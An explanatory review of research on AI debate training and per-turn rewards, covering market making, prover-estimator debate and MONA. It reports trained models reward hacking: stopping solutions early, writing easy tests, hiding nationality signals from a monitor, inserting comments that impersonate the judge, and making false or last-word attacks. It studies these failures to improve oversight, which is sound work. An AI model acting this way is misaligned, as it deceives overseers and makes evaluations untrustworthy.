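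The problem can arise even when no one lies. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) gives an example in which a seller of information can only tell the truth. A buyer thinks an event has a 10% chance. One true fact raises this to 40%, and a second, which puts the first in context, lowers it to 20%. Suppose the buyer pays for information according to how much it improves the forecast, judged by what the buyer knows after reading it. With logarithmic scoring and the paper's definition of value, the first fact alone is worth about 0.31 and the two together about 0.04, so the seller earns more by leaving out the context. (The paper prints the gains for the case where the event happens, which come out in the same order.)

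Rewarding each turn for the change it produces may suit other kinds of conversation better than debate. *EIBench* (2026) trains models to handle upset users, played by a simulator that updates the user's emotional state after every reply. It adds a reward for each reply that leaves the user calmer or more willing to engage, however the conversation ends. Calming the user is close to the goal itself, whereas in a debate Bob gains nothing from the judge leaning towards him halfway through if he goes on to lose.

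### Market making

If the trouble is that a running opinion isn't a forecast, one remedy is to train a forecaster and pay for moving the forecast. Hubinger (2020), in *AI safety via market making*, proposes this as a replacement for ordinary debate. The setup has a person, a predictor and an adversary, and for a yes-or-no question it runs as follows:

1. The predictor gives the probability that the person will answer yes at the end of the procedure.
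2. The adversary, which may argue for either side, writes a message meant to move that probability as far as possible.
3. The predictor reads the message and predicts again, and the two repeat this until the prediction settles.

The adversary earns |p′ − p| for each message, where p is the prediction before the message and p′ is the prediction after it. The predictor earns more when each of its predictions is closer to the final one. After training, the developers keep the predictor and discard the adversary.

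The name comes from a comparison with prediction markets. The predictor sets a price, and the adversary is a trader who can influence the event it bets on, in this case by making arguments. The trader makes money by moving the true probability away from the price, so a stable price suggests that no available argument would do so. A settled prediction should therefore be what the person would think after hearing every relevant argument.

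In the bluffing debate, the judge's belief jumped from 0.40 to 0.80. In market making, a trained predictor forecasts the person's final opinion, and the same adversary can earn a reward by exposing the bluff in the next message. Once the predictor has learned that this usually happens, the bluff no longer moves the forecast and earns nothing. Market making therefore rewards each message for the change it causes, like the scheme that rewarded Bob's bluff, but it measures that change in a forecast of the final opinion.

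Hubinger stresses that the adversary must be myopic, meaning that it cares only about the reward for its current message. Otherwise it might release its information in small pieces to earn more in total. With a reward of |p′ − p|, splitting an argument into pieces that all move the prediction in the same direction gains nothing, since moving from 0.40 to 0.90 earns 0.50 in one step or in five. The adversary earns more if it first drives the prediction down to 0.20 with a misleading fact and then up to 0.90, for a total of 0.20 + 0.70 = 0.90.

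Katja Grace earlier suggested rewarding a liar whenever the liar's information changes your mind, and Paul Christiano abandoned the idea because of the same weakness. Hubinger treats the need for myopia as an advantage, because checking that a model doesn't plan beyond its current message should be easier than checking that it plans to the end of a debate and no further. *From Competition to Coordination* (2025), on market making for groups of language models, also lists myopia as a key intended benefit. Neither shows that training can produce a myopic adversary. A truly myopic adversary would also have no reason to get anyone to commit to a definition unless the predictor already understood what the definition was for.

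A commenter on Hubinger's post objects that market making limits what the person can check, because they have to reach the right conclusion from the arguments given, whereas a debate judge only has to decide which of two arguments is better. Suppose the question is the sum of N numbers, and each argument may mention only two of them. A debate can settle it in about log N messages by halving the list, as in the prime-counting example, but market making needs about N. If the adversary could cite the predictor's own answers for each half, market making would need fewer messages, but the person would then be relying on predictions they can't check.

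Hubinger also concedes that the prediction may converge on a wrong answer. If a false argument convinces people more than any reply to it does, the predictor will learn to accurately forecast their false belief.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, also reward changes in a probability, but they use the opponent's probability. They are trying to avoid obfuscated arguments, which are chains of claims with a flaw that nobody can locate. In their example, Alice says that an enormous number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. She divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that no range contains one. Both debaters know from a fast test that the number isn't prime, so one of her claims must be false, but finding out which would require factoring the number. In the older kind of recursive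 debate, her opponent, Bob, has to pick the false claim, and he will probably pick a true one and lose.

In the new protocol, he doesn't have to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, answers the question, and Bob, the estimator, says how probable it is that the claim is true. Alice then bets that his probability is too high or too low and breaks the claim into q subclaims. Bob gives probabilities for those, Alice chooses one to examine next, and they repeat this for several rounds until they reach something a person can judge directly. The rounds count down from k = d to 0, and Alice's payment in round k is

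$$r_k=\frac{1}{\rho^{k}}\;s_k\,\big(M(z)-\hat p_k\big)$$

Bob gets −r_k. p̂ is the probability Bob gave earlier for the claim under discussion, and s is Alice's bet, +1 for "too low", −1 for "too high" and 0 for "about right". The protocol draws truth values z for the subclaims from Bob's new probabilities, and M(z) is 1 if those values make the claim true and 0 otherwise. On average, the bracket is therefore the probability implied by Bob's new numbers minus the one he gave before. If he gave the claim 40% and his numbers for the subclaims imply 60%, an Alice who bet "too low" earns 0.20 times the round's weight on average. In round 0, a person's judgement replaces M(z). Alice has to supply the evidence for that round without seeing the rest of the debate, so she can't tailor it.

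The number ρ describes how sensitive the argument is to mistakes, and it also sets the weights. With ρ = 4 and d = 2, they are:

| Stage | What decides Alice's payment | Most she can earn |
|---|---|---|
| Opening answer | Whether a draw from Bob's first probability agrees with her answer | 1/64 |
| Round 2 | Bob's first probability against his numbers for the subclaims | 1/16 |
| Round 1 | His number for the chosen subclaim against those for its parts | 1/4 |
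| Round 0 | His last number against a person's judgement | 1 |

These rewards give the most weight to the last round, the only one in which a person checks anything, whereas total scores gave the most weight to early impressions.

Bob can answer the obfuscated claim about primes by saying that exactly one range contains a factor and that all ranges are equally likely to contain it. With ten ranges, he gives each of Alice's claims a 90% chance of being true. She can't tell which one is false either, so she will most likely choose a true one, where he is off by only 10 percentage points. If she splits that range into ten and obfuscates again, he is off by about 1 point. He has to give a joint distribution over the ten claims, because treating ten estimates of 90% as independent would imply a 35% chance that all the claims are true, and he knows that one is false.

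Bob can also lie by giving a true claim a low probability. He must then keep his later numbers consistent with the lie or be penalized for the inconsistency. If he stays consistent, he must be wrong about some subclaim by at least 1/ρ of his original error. Alice can pick that subclaim for the next round, where errors are penalized ρ times as heavily, so Bob gains nothing by delaying the penalty. In the proof, the errors from successive rounds cancel, leaving Bob with a loss of 3/64 of his opening error when ρ = 4 and d = 2.

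### What the guarantee covers

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two bounds on Alice's average payoff. If she is honest and the assumptions hold, she gets at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on nearly all questions against any Bob, however powerful. For any Alice, some Bob can limit her to that amount times the fraction of questions she answers correctly, plus a small error η. With the weights above, an honest Alice who is always right gets at least 0.0156, and one who is right 60% of the time gets at most 0.0094 plus η. Alice therefore answers almost all questions correctly at an equilibrium where she commits to a policy and Bob then finds his best response to it.

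The result for an honest Alice rests on two assumptions. She must be able to answer correctly every subclaim that her argument raises, which rules out honest arguments that depend on things she can't settle. The argument must also be stable: if each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion may be wrong with probability at most ρε. An argument from many studies can meet this condition easily. If two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, flaws in a few of them don't matter much, and ρ is 4. A proof with 20 essential steps is far more fragile, because an error in any step invalidates it, and its ρ is 20. With the same number of rounds, the honest payoff is then 1/8,000 instead of 1/64.

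The four-turn example is about a proof, so it falls on the unstable side of this line. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could give machine-checkable proofs of mathematical subclaims and keep the protocol for less precise ones. When stability fails, some correct arguments lose, but Bob can still stop a dishonest Alice from winning. An earlier preprint defined stability differently, which left an error in the main theorem that the July 2026 revision corrects.

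Bob's side of the guarantee requires a lot of computation. The size of his strategy, measured in queries to Alice's, grows with 2^(3q), which is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten. It also grows with 1/η², and η has to be well under 0.006 to separate the two Alices above. A more serious problem for training is that the proof builds Bob's strategy with a procedure that needs the true answers, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that nobody could run it. The proof shows that a good enough Bob exists but leaves open whether reinforcement learning would find him.

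The protocol does make Bob's job easier in one respect, because it gives him something to learn from in every debate. If he had to name the flaw and did so in only 2% of his critiques, he would have to wait for one of those rare successes to learn from. When he estimates a probability instead, he can be rewarded for lowering it slightly.

Rewarding every round still leaves open which turn deserves the credit. The theorem concerns each debater's total reward over all rounds. Alice chooses a subclaim only after the current round has been rewarded, so everything she gains from choosing well comes later. If the training algorithm credited each round with only its own reward, she would never learn to choose well. Each turn by Alice or Bob needs credit for the rewards from then until the end of the debate, as it did with a single verdict. Because Bob responds to Alice in the equilibrium, Brown-Cohen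 and colleagues also recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that she always learns against an opponent who has adapted to her latest arguments.

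## Do per-turn rewards help debaters find refutations?

Per-turn rewards can help if a refutation has stages and the judge can recognise the early ones. Suppose that refuting Alice's proof takes Bob two turns. In turn 2 he points to the step that fails, and in turn 4 he proves that it fails. The judge doesn't change sides until turn 4. With a single verdict, Bob is rewarded for pointing to the right step only if he then proves that it fails, which he rarely does early in training.

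In this version of the four-turn example, Bob points to the right step in 10% of his critiques, then proves it wrong in 20% of the closings that follow. He still completes a refutation in 2% of his debates, and he still wins 90% of the time with one and 40% without. After pointing to the right step, he wins 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 40% = 50% of the time, only 10 percentage points more than when he doesn't point to it. The average push on the log-odds of pointing is therefore 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.009. If the judge gives an extra reward of 0.5 for pointing to the right step, the push becomes 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.054. The push toward emphatic closings is 0.025, so the extra reward raises the push toward pointing from about a third of that to about twice that.

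Per-turn rewards also help Bob learn the proof. At first only 10% of debates give him a chance to practise it, and its average push is 0.008. Once he points to the right step half the time, the push rises to 0.04, even though the judge gives no separate reward for the proof. The benefit grows as success at each stage gets rarer. If each stage had a 1% chance, Bob would complete a refutation once in 10,000 debates but point to the right step once in 100.

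The extra reward has to be a bonus on top of the verdict. Under the safe scheme, in which changes in the judge's belief add up to the verdict, Bob gets the same total if he loses after pointing to the right step as he does if he loses after complaining about notation. A bonus speeds up the search because it rewards Bob for something other than winning, which also makes it exploitable.

### When the judge can't see progress

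To award the bonus correctly, the judge must recognise that a step is doubtful before Bob has shown why. This is realistic for some flaws, such as a missing case in a proof by cases. The judge can see that gap as soon as Bob points to it, even if nobody yet knows whether it matters.

In the prime-counting game, the judge can't reward each pick, because it can't tell whether Bob has picked the right half to dispute until the debaters reach a single number. Bob would learn much faster with such rewards. If exactly one half is wrong each time and he picks at random, he picks correctly in all ten rounds only once in 1,024 games on average.

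Other flaws can't be found in stages. If Alice divides by zero, Bob either notices it or he doesn't, and criticizing the line before the division brings him no closer to a refutation in any way the judge could reward. If 98% of critiques contain no progress, their scores differ only because of tone, length and the judge's inconsistency, and Bob learns from those differences.

Debaters would not learn some of those lessons from a single final verdict. Suppose that an alarmed tone in turn 2 raises the judge's score by 20 percentage points, and that Alice's rebuttal then removes the whole effect. A single final verdict would not reinforce the tone. If the judge's score after turn 2 also counts as a reward, and half of Bob's critiques sound alarmed, the push towards an alarmed tone is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.05, about five times the push towards naming the flaw in the original example.

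### Whether outcomes are enough in theory

Researchers long assumed that learning from outcomes alone must take far more data than learning from a reward at each step. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, show that it often doesn't. They consider a fixed collection of recorded episodes. Under process supervision, the record includes the true reward for every step. Under outcome supervision, it includes only the total. Their method fits a reward to each step so that the fitted rewards add up to the recorded totals, and then trains on the fitted rewards. The error in the estimated value of a policy is at most about

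$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{n}}$$

where H is the number of steps in an episode, n is the number of episodes, |R| is the number of candidate reward functions and δ is the allowed chance of failure. C measures coverage. It is the largest factor by which the policy takes some action in some situation more often than the recorded data does. Standard methods that see every step's reward need good coverage as well, so outcome supervision costs at most a polynomial factor in H.

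Jia and colleagues show that, around situations the data often revisits, there is a limit on how far fitted rewards can be too high on one step and too low on the next while still matching every total. What comes before such a situation varies independently of what comes after it, so errors before it can't reliably cancel errors after it.

Debates rarely revisit a situation, because the situation is the whole transcript so far. C therefore compares entire transcripts, much like the probability ratio in Gao and colleagues' guarantee. For a refutation with two stages that each have a 1% chance, C is at least 10,000, so the reassurance is weakest where refutations are rare. Labelling every step of the same records wouldn't fix that, because Bob can't learn a message from labels if the records don't contain it.

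A learner that gathers its own data can use step rewards to decide where to look next. In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) show that step rewards can greatly reduce the number of attempts a learner needs. They construct a two-step task whose reward is described by d numbers. With a reward at each step, known algorithms find a nearly optimal policy in a number of attempts that grows with d². Any algorithm that receives only the total reward needs a number that grows exponentially in d. They also give an algorithm that learns efficiently from totals, but the number of attempts it needs depends on the variety of situations that different policies could reach, which is vast in debate. They warn that an algorithm that first fits step rewards to the totals and then uses them to guide exploration can get permanently stuck where it collects no informative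 data.

Both papers assume that the step rewards are correct. A judge's opinion of a single turn is a guess, so the exponential advantage is the most that per-turn judging could offer.

Jia and colleagues also show that rewarding each action with its advantage under a fixed reference policy leaves the best policy unchanged, because a policy's total advantage equals its value minus the reference policy's value. Rewarding each action with its Q-value, the expected final reward after taking it, can make training favour a worse policy. A judge's score for how well Bob is doing resembles a Q-value, while a score for how much his message improved his prospects resembles an advantage. The result is for a single learner, so in debate it holds only while Alice's policy stays fixed.

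### Step scores in mathematical reasoning

Most experiments with step rewards come from mathematics, where one model writes a solution without an opponent. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) credit Uesato and colleagues (2022) with proposing the approach for language models and Lightman and colleagues (2023) with extending it. In the 2023 experiment, people marked each step of sample solutions as right or wrong, and a verifier learned to predict the marks. According to *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), this improved performance by about 8% over a verifier trained only on whether final answers were right. The result shows that step labels make a better checker of finished solutions, but not that a model learns well when it trains against the checker's scores.

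Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, tested exactly that. They trained a step scorer on the human marks and used its scores as rewards for Qwen models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. The usual rule credits each step with the sum of all scores from that step onwards. Their alternative credits it with the lowest:

$$G_t=\begin{cases}\min(r_t,\dots,r_n) & t\le w\\ 0 & t>w\end{cases}$$

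Here r is a step's score and w is the worst step in the solution. Steps after the worst one get nothing, because the solution has already failed. For the 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, the results were:

| Reward | What happened in training | Average score on five mathematics tests |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | – | 39.5 |
| Right or wrong final answer | Stable | 48.3 |
| Step scores, summed | Collapsed at step 25 | About 30 by step 80 |
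| Step scores, lowest | Reward hacking from step 270 | 48.3 |
| Step scores, lowest, plus known answers for a tenth of the problems | Stable | 53.3 |

The paper prints 49.3 for the run that used only the lowest step scores, but its five test results average 48.3. The figures for the more stable runs come from the best saved version of each model, so the hacking that began at step 270 doesn't lower them. The 53.3 is also high almost entirely because of one competition test, where the score jumped from 60.0 to 82.5. On the two other models, the mixture beat the better of the single rewards by a more believable 2 to 3 points.

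With step scores, the model needed about 30% as many training steps to reach the accuracy it got from training on final answers. If dense rewards helped as much in debate, Bob could improve much more with the same compute.

The hacking is less encouraging. Under the summed rule, the model learned to write high-scoring opening remarks about how to approach the problem and stop before solving it. In the late failure under the lowest-score rule, it wrote things like "Thank you" or nothing at all. The scorer evaluated each step without access to later steps, so it couldn't penalise a missing solution. A judge who scores turn 2 before reading turn 4 has the same problem, since Bob could be rewarded for promising a devastating analysis that he never delivers.

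The lowest-score rule suits Alice, since one bad step ruins a proof. Bob needs the opposite rule, which credits him with his highest-scoring objection, because one good objection is enough to win and bad ones shouldn't count against him. This would stop him from adding up small rewards for quibbles, but he could still gain by raising many of them, since a fallible judge might mistake one for a real flaw. If the judge makes that mistake 5% of the time, ten independent quibbles have a 40% chance of fooling it at least once.

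A similar failure occurred when a judge scored whole turns. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) trains agents to edit video, and a judge rewards good conduct on each turn, such as inspecting the footage and reflecting on mistakes. When those rewards had a fixed weight, the agents inspected and reflected more and more, and ran out of turns. They failed to finish in 44.1% of attempts, compared with 0.3% when only the outcome was rewarded. After the 30th update, the judge's turn scores kept rising while outcomes got worse. Reducing the weight to zero between updates 20 and 30 reduced the problem and kept the early guidance.

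That schedule would make sense in debate because the bonus is most useful while refutations are rare. Once Bob reliably points to the right step, the verdict can reinforce the rest.

### How a debater might exploit the scores

Three distortions seem likely if a judge scores each turn of a debate:

| Distortion | Why the scores would encourage it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Early alarm: Bob announces a fatal flaw before he has found one | The judge scores the claim before Alice can answer it | Only predicted as an effect of per-turn scores |
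| One point split into many | Each fragment earns its own reward | Predicted for debate; reasoning models have piled up easy rewards for planning |
| No preparatory questions | A question gains nothing in the turn that asks it | Only predicted; the video editors did too much preparation |

Debaters can exaggerate without per-turn scores, as the Bob trained by Kenton and colleagues did when only the judge's final votes counted. The prediction is that scoring each turn would make the exaggeration worse.

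*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* used debate to label solutions and found that most of the improvement came from the critic's opening stance, while rebuttals neither raised nor lowered the quality of the verdict. Debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge alone at telling right from wrong solutions. This makes early alarm more plausible, because judges like these apparently treat "this solution is wrong" as useful evidence in itself. A score after the critique would then reward Bob for taking a side, and he could earn most of it without a refutation. But if rebuttals don't change the verdict, a false alarm would still stand at the end, and a single final verdict would reward it too.

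The third prediction assumes that the judge reports which debater is winning. The judge in the video-editing experiment instead rewarded careful preparation directly, which produced too much of it. Similarly, if a debate judge were instructed to reward clarifying questions, Bob might learn to keep asking for definitions until he reached the word limit.

The safest bonuses are probably those that a program can check without relying on the judge's opinion. For example, developers could take correct proofs, break one step in each, and reward Bob only if he names the broken step. He would have to be limited to one guess per proof, since otherwise he could list every step and always include the right one. Planted errors may also be easier to spot than the errors Alice makes when she is trying to win, so this reward would be more useful early in Bob's training than late in it.

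### Short-sighted credit as a safeguard

Crediting a turn only with its own score has looked like a defect so far, because it stops Bob from learning to prepare an argument. Farquhar and colleagues argue that it can be a safety feature. Their method is called myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, or MONA. It trains each action a in situation s to maximise

$$r^I(s,a)+r^A(s,a)$$

where the first term is the immediate reward and the second is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. Later rewards don't feed back into earlier actions. The model can still learn plans, but only those whose individual steps look sensible to the overseer in advance.

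The MONA paper tested its method with Gemini 1.5 Flash models on two two-step tasks. In the first task, the model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write correct but trivially easy tests, followed by code that passed them without solving the problem. The model trained with MONA got lower rewards in training but did better on thorough tests that the researchers had held back.

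In the second task, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text alone. By design, nationality perfectly predicted the right decision in the data, and a monitor penalised any mention of it. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to describe the finances of applicants from unfavoured countries more negatively and to use that tone when deciding, which the monitor didn't detect. With MONA, the model scored about as well as possible without using nationality. The two methods used identical rewards and differed only in whether the reward for the second step also trained the first.

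Something similar could happen in debate. Bob might introduce a slightly misleading term that looks harmless in turn 2, then use it in turn 4 to make a sound step seem false. Rewarding both turns with the final verdict would reinforce the whole trick. Under MONA, turn 2 would get no credit for the term's use in turn 4.

The overseer must base the approval on foresight, not on what actually happens next. When Farquhar and colleagues replaced the approval with the result of letting a frozen model complete the loan task, the hidden signalling came back. This is a problem for combining MONA with replays, because branching rollouts and value models trained on verdicts both bring the outcome back into the credit for early turns. Even scoring Bob's critique after Alice has replied to it would break the rule.

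The drawback is that the model can't learn good plans that the overseer fails to anticipate. Farquhar and colleagues cite move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to expert players but turned out to be brilliant. In debate, a judge who doesn't see why Bob wants a definition won't approve of his asking for one, so Bob never writes the refutation that the definition would have made possible. In a third experiment, a small grid game, noisier approval meant that the agent had to look further ahead to solve the task at all. But even with a lot of noise, some intermediate horizon gave good performance without reward hacking. For a long debate, that suggests letting credit flow back a turn or two, rather than not at all or through the whole debate.

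MONA also doesn't prevent tricks that fit in one message. In the programming task, a model could still write code that recognised the expected tests and returned the memorised answers. The tricks that debate training has produced, bold text and talk of catastrophic flaws, also fit in one message. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems, and the case for using it in debate looks even weaker until someone observes a trick that spans several turns.

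### Tests with several agents

The closest to a direct comparison of final and per-turn rewards comes from work on self-correction. In *PAG* (2025), one model alternates between answering a question and checking its own answer, and is normally rewarded for each turn that is correct. Either the answering or the checking collapsed when only the last turn was rewarded, and also when every turn except the first answer was rewarded.

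Removing per-turn rewards also changed the model's objective, so this result is weaker support for them than it appears. If the last turn is a check, the model gets full reward for correctly judging a wrong answer. It can then do well by writing obviously wrong answers, which may explain the collapse. Adversarial debate doesn't have that incentive, because Alice gains nothing when Bob correctly identifies her mistake.

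In *MAPoRL2*, Park, Han and colleagues (2025) trained models for cooperative debate, in which several agents answer the same question, read each other's answers and revise their own. On every turn, a separate verifier scores how likely each answer is to be right. Each turn's reward averages the agent's own score with the scores all the agents get later, so an agent can gain from a message that helps the others.

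The paper includes a simple model of why that matters. On each turn, an agent can give a conventional answer or contribute a partial idea. The partial idea scores less on that turn, but with enough of them the group can solve a problem that no agent could solve alone. An agent that counted only its current score would never contribute one. Bob's preparatory question raises the same difficulty. In simulations with 10 and 20 turns, an agent learning alongside a fixed partner tended to avoid contributing, even when the partner contributed 50–70% of the time. Two agents that adapted to each other contributed much more.

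Training made the later turns useful for real language models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. Models trained on logical inference and tested on school mathematics improved from 67.7% on the first turn to 72.0% on the third, while untrained models fell from 67.7% to 64.0%.

Park and colleagues then added explicit bonuses for good discussion. One rewarded an agent for switching to the right answer when the majority had it, and penalised it for abandoning the right answer in the same situation. The bonus had an effect, though not quite the one its name suggests:

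| What the agent did when the majority was right | Without the bonus | With the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Switched from wrong to right | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Switched from right to wrong | 5.3% | 2.7% |

The agents made fewer new mistakes but corrected slightly fewer old ones. In this experiment, bonuses for influencing other agents changed the corresponding measures by at most 0.3 percentage points. These included a reward for persuading others of the truth, which seems to be the closest cooperative equivalent of a reward for refutation.

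Later experiments also found small effects. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Solo and Consistency*, trained a small model to choose which messages each agent in a cooperative debate should read. The model received its largest reward when an agent's answer changed from wrong to right, and an equal penalty when it changed from right to wrong. Accuracy was 65.2% with the full reward scheme and 64.3% with plain rewards of plus or minus one, on a 100-problem test where repeated runs varied by about 3 points. In the cooperative debates of Pulici and colleagues, removing rounds or agents lowered accuracy significantly over ten training runs, but changing the credit rule did not. These experiments compare one detailed reward with another, or test credit for a final answer, so they don't show whether scoring every turn works better than scoring only the last one.

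### Prover-estimator debate in practice

Guan and Hou (*When Debate Fails*, 2026) were the first to train language models on prover-estimator debate, which uses bets on probabilities to avoid obfuscated arguments. Each debate was about whether a given answer to a multiple-choice question about a long passage was right. Other language models acted as the oracle by voting on whether claims were true.

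Both debaters started as copies of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. After every batch of debates, the estimator trained directly on the oracle's labels, with a penalty of (y − p)² for giving probability p to a subclaim with truth value y. The prover trained after every fifth batch on its total reward for each debate, with a penalty for drifting from its original behaviour.

Neither the prover nor the estimator learned much. The estimator's accuracy fluctuated around 60% with no clear upward trend, and its penalties stayed noisy. The prover's average reward stayed mostly negative, and its behaviour barely changed. Versions with 3 and 8 billion parameters did no better. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter version, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave nearly everything a probability near 50%.

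Guan and Hou conclude that the incentives in the theory don't translate into something gradient-based training can learn, and that scale alone doesn't explain the failure. The experiments don't support the claim about scale. The main setup trained for at most 100 batches, which gave the prover at most 20 updates, with a penalty for changing, so it would be surprising if it had moved far. The short training is understandable, since the 8-billion-parameter run took four days for 120 batches, but it is still uninformative. The debates were also shallow, and by the paper's own account the rewards were only weakly related to correctness. With incoherent subclaims, even a perfect oracle would have had trouble supplying useful labels.

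The results provide even less evidence about dense rewards for debaters, because only the estimator received a label for each subclaim. The prover had to learn to make an argument and choose where to press it, but it learned from the total for the debate. The experiment does show that dense labels aren't sufficient. The estimator had plenty of them and still didn't become well calibrated, most likely because the labels were noisy and the subclaims made little sense. Guan and Hou sensibly propose fixing those problems first, by testing the oracle on claims with known answers and training the estimator on clean subclaims before the two debaters train together.

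As of December 2026, no published study appears to have compared final and per-turn judge rewards in adversarial debate using the same debaters, judge and amount of training. Kenton and colleagues attach only penalties to individual messages. A critique or rebuttal over the word limit loses reward in proportion to the excess, and a message without a valid reasoning format gets −1 in place of its whole reward. A program can check both rules without evaluating who is right.

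## What have debate training runs taught debaters to do?

Nearly all published debate training runs have rewarded debaters only for the verdict, apart from penalties for length and format. Most of the recent runs have produced better opening answers. It is harder to tell whether the critic learned to refute, because its reward rises whether it finds more real flaws or just attacks more convincingly.

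### An early run without replies

In 2023, Radhakrishnan at Anthropic trained debaters based on Claude 2 to argue about passages that the judge couldn't read. Each debater defended one of two answers in a single statement without seeing its opponent's statement, so it could anticipate objections but couldn't refute anything its opponent had written. Its main reward was the judge's log-odds in favour of its answer. In earlier attempts at longer debates, the models had failed to engage with their opponents. Because each debater had only one turn, there was no credit to divide between turns.

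The judge was trained alongside the debaters, using the right answers, and its accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7% in 50 training steps. Both figures average over the same pool of debaters, so the gain comes from training the judge. Stronger debaters didn't clearly make it more accurate. A year later, *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* added a second turn in which debaters could reply, but judges did no better than with one-turn debates.

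### Agreeing first and attacking last

In a small 2026 experiment, one debater, Alice, wrote her own solution to a mathematics problem and another, Bob, criticised it. Both debaters were the same 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the main judge was an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that stayed fixed during training. In the two-turn version, Bob criticised the solution once. In the four-turn version, Alice then rebutted and Bob spoke again. Each update used 512 debates, eight on each of 64 questions. The algorithm compared each debater's reward with the average for that role on that question, and gave both of Bob's turns the same advantage. The published curves come from a single random seed.

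Alice's accuracy on new problems rose in both versions. With the Llama judge, debate improved it more than training Alice on the judge's opinion alone, but less than training her on correct answers. When the judge was a copy of the Qwen model, the methods performed about equally well, probably because that judge could already classify solutions almost perfectly.

Bob learned to attack nearly every solution in harsh, emotive language, calling it incomplete or inadequate whether or not it was. In the four-turn version, he learned to begin by agreeing that the solution looked correct, then call it wrong in his closing, when Alice could no longer reply. After about 50 updates in that version, the Llama judge was rejecting many more correct solutions. The stronger judge also came to reject more of them, but more slowly.

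Alice kept improving while the judge got worse, which can happen if the judge still accepts right solutions more often than wrong ones. Suppose 80% of her solutions are right. At first, the judge accepts 90% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones, so 84% of its verdicts are correct. Once Bob attacks everything, it accepts 30% of the right ones and 5% of the wrong ones, so only 43% of its verdicts are correct. A right solution now raises Alice's chance of winning by 25 percentage points instead of 50, so she keeps learning to be right, but more slowly.

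Badly assigned credit probably doesn't explain Bob's early agreement, because errors in credit cancel over many debates. The verdict reinforced both his turns equally, so in a single debate, agreeing in turn 2 may just have shared the credit for the attack in turn 4. But Bob plays about 51,000 debates in 100 updates. With the win rates of the four-turn example, a fifty-fifty choice that affects nothing would get a total push of about 56 in either direction by chance, while a real effect of one percentage point would push it by 128. If Bob came to agree more often during training, agreeing probably helped him a little, perhaps by giving Alice nothing to rebut. It could also be a leftover from his initial habits that hurt his results too little for training to remove. One seed isn't enough to settle this, but replaying the debates with a different turn 2 could.

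The false attacks are easier to explain. Bob gains nothing by admitting that Alice is right, so when she is right, he can win only by misleading the judge. If 80% of her solutions are right, he is in that position in 80% of his training debates. The experimenters attributed the false attacks to this one-sided reward and to his advantage in speaking last. Their design can't separate the two causes, because Bob spoke last in both versions.

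Kenton and colleagues add that the Qwen model could already solve most of these problems, and they think this is why the experimenters limited its reasoning to 768 tokens. If so, Alice may have improved partly by learning to reason within the limit. Bob would also have had few wrong solutions to practise refuting.

### What the Gemini runs gained

The harder problems in the runs of Kenton and colleagues left more room for improvement. They compared Alice's best accuracy on held-out problems under three rewards:

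| What decides Alice's reward | Training runs | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The judge, after reading her solution | 3 | 72.6% |
| The judge, after reading her solution and Bob's critique | 4 | 74.7% |
| Whether her final answer is correct | 1 | 77.3% |

Debate gained 2.1 of a possible 4.7 percentage points, or 45% of the gap. That percentage is rather uncertain because it is the ratio of two small differences. If debate's best accuracy were 73.7%, the lower end of its 95% interval, debate would have closed only 23% of the gap. The interval is also too narrow because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

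The runs with and without Bob differed more after Alice's accuracy peaked. Without Bob, her reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. She learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or Bob and approved her solution, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained these comments. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With Bob, her accuracy stayed near its peak, and the judge's verdicts stayed correlated with the truth for much longer.

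Some of this stability may come from slower training. The debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate of the runs without Bob, and only about half of each batch trained Alice's solutions. Both changes would delay judge hacking even if Bob contributed nothing. They are a weaker explanation for the higher peak, but a run without Bob at the lower learning rate would still be a fairer comparison.

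### Real refutations and bluffs

Bob did sometimes refute Alice. In one debate, 65% of the way through training, Alice had to minimise the product of two sums that added up to 8. She showed that the first sum had to be at least about 3.62, assumed it could equal that, and got a product of about 15.86. Within his 100-word limit, Bob pointed out that this was impossible, because a cubic equation that needs three positive roots would then have only one real root. The judge worked through the cubic, agreed with Bob and ruled against Alice. The flaw was real and changed the answer, since the true minimum is 22√11 − 57, or about 15.97.

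In another debate from about the same stage, Alice correctly solved a problem about logarithms, and Bob accused her of contradicting herself over a special case. The judge checked the case and rejected his objection. Both critiques use the phrase "single, outcome-changing error", which comes from Bob's prompt, so the judge had to check the mathematics to tell the valid critique from the invalid one.

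The paper describes two main habits in Bob's critiques. He pointed out steps that Alice had really skipped, and he quibbled about the wording of the problem. The paper doesn't count how many of his critiques were right. He often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end, as one would expect from his reward. This was true with every prompt, including one that called him an honest broker and told him to confirm correct solutions.

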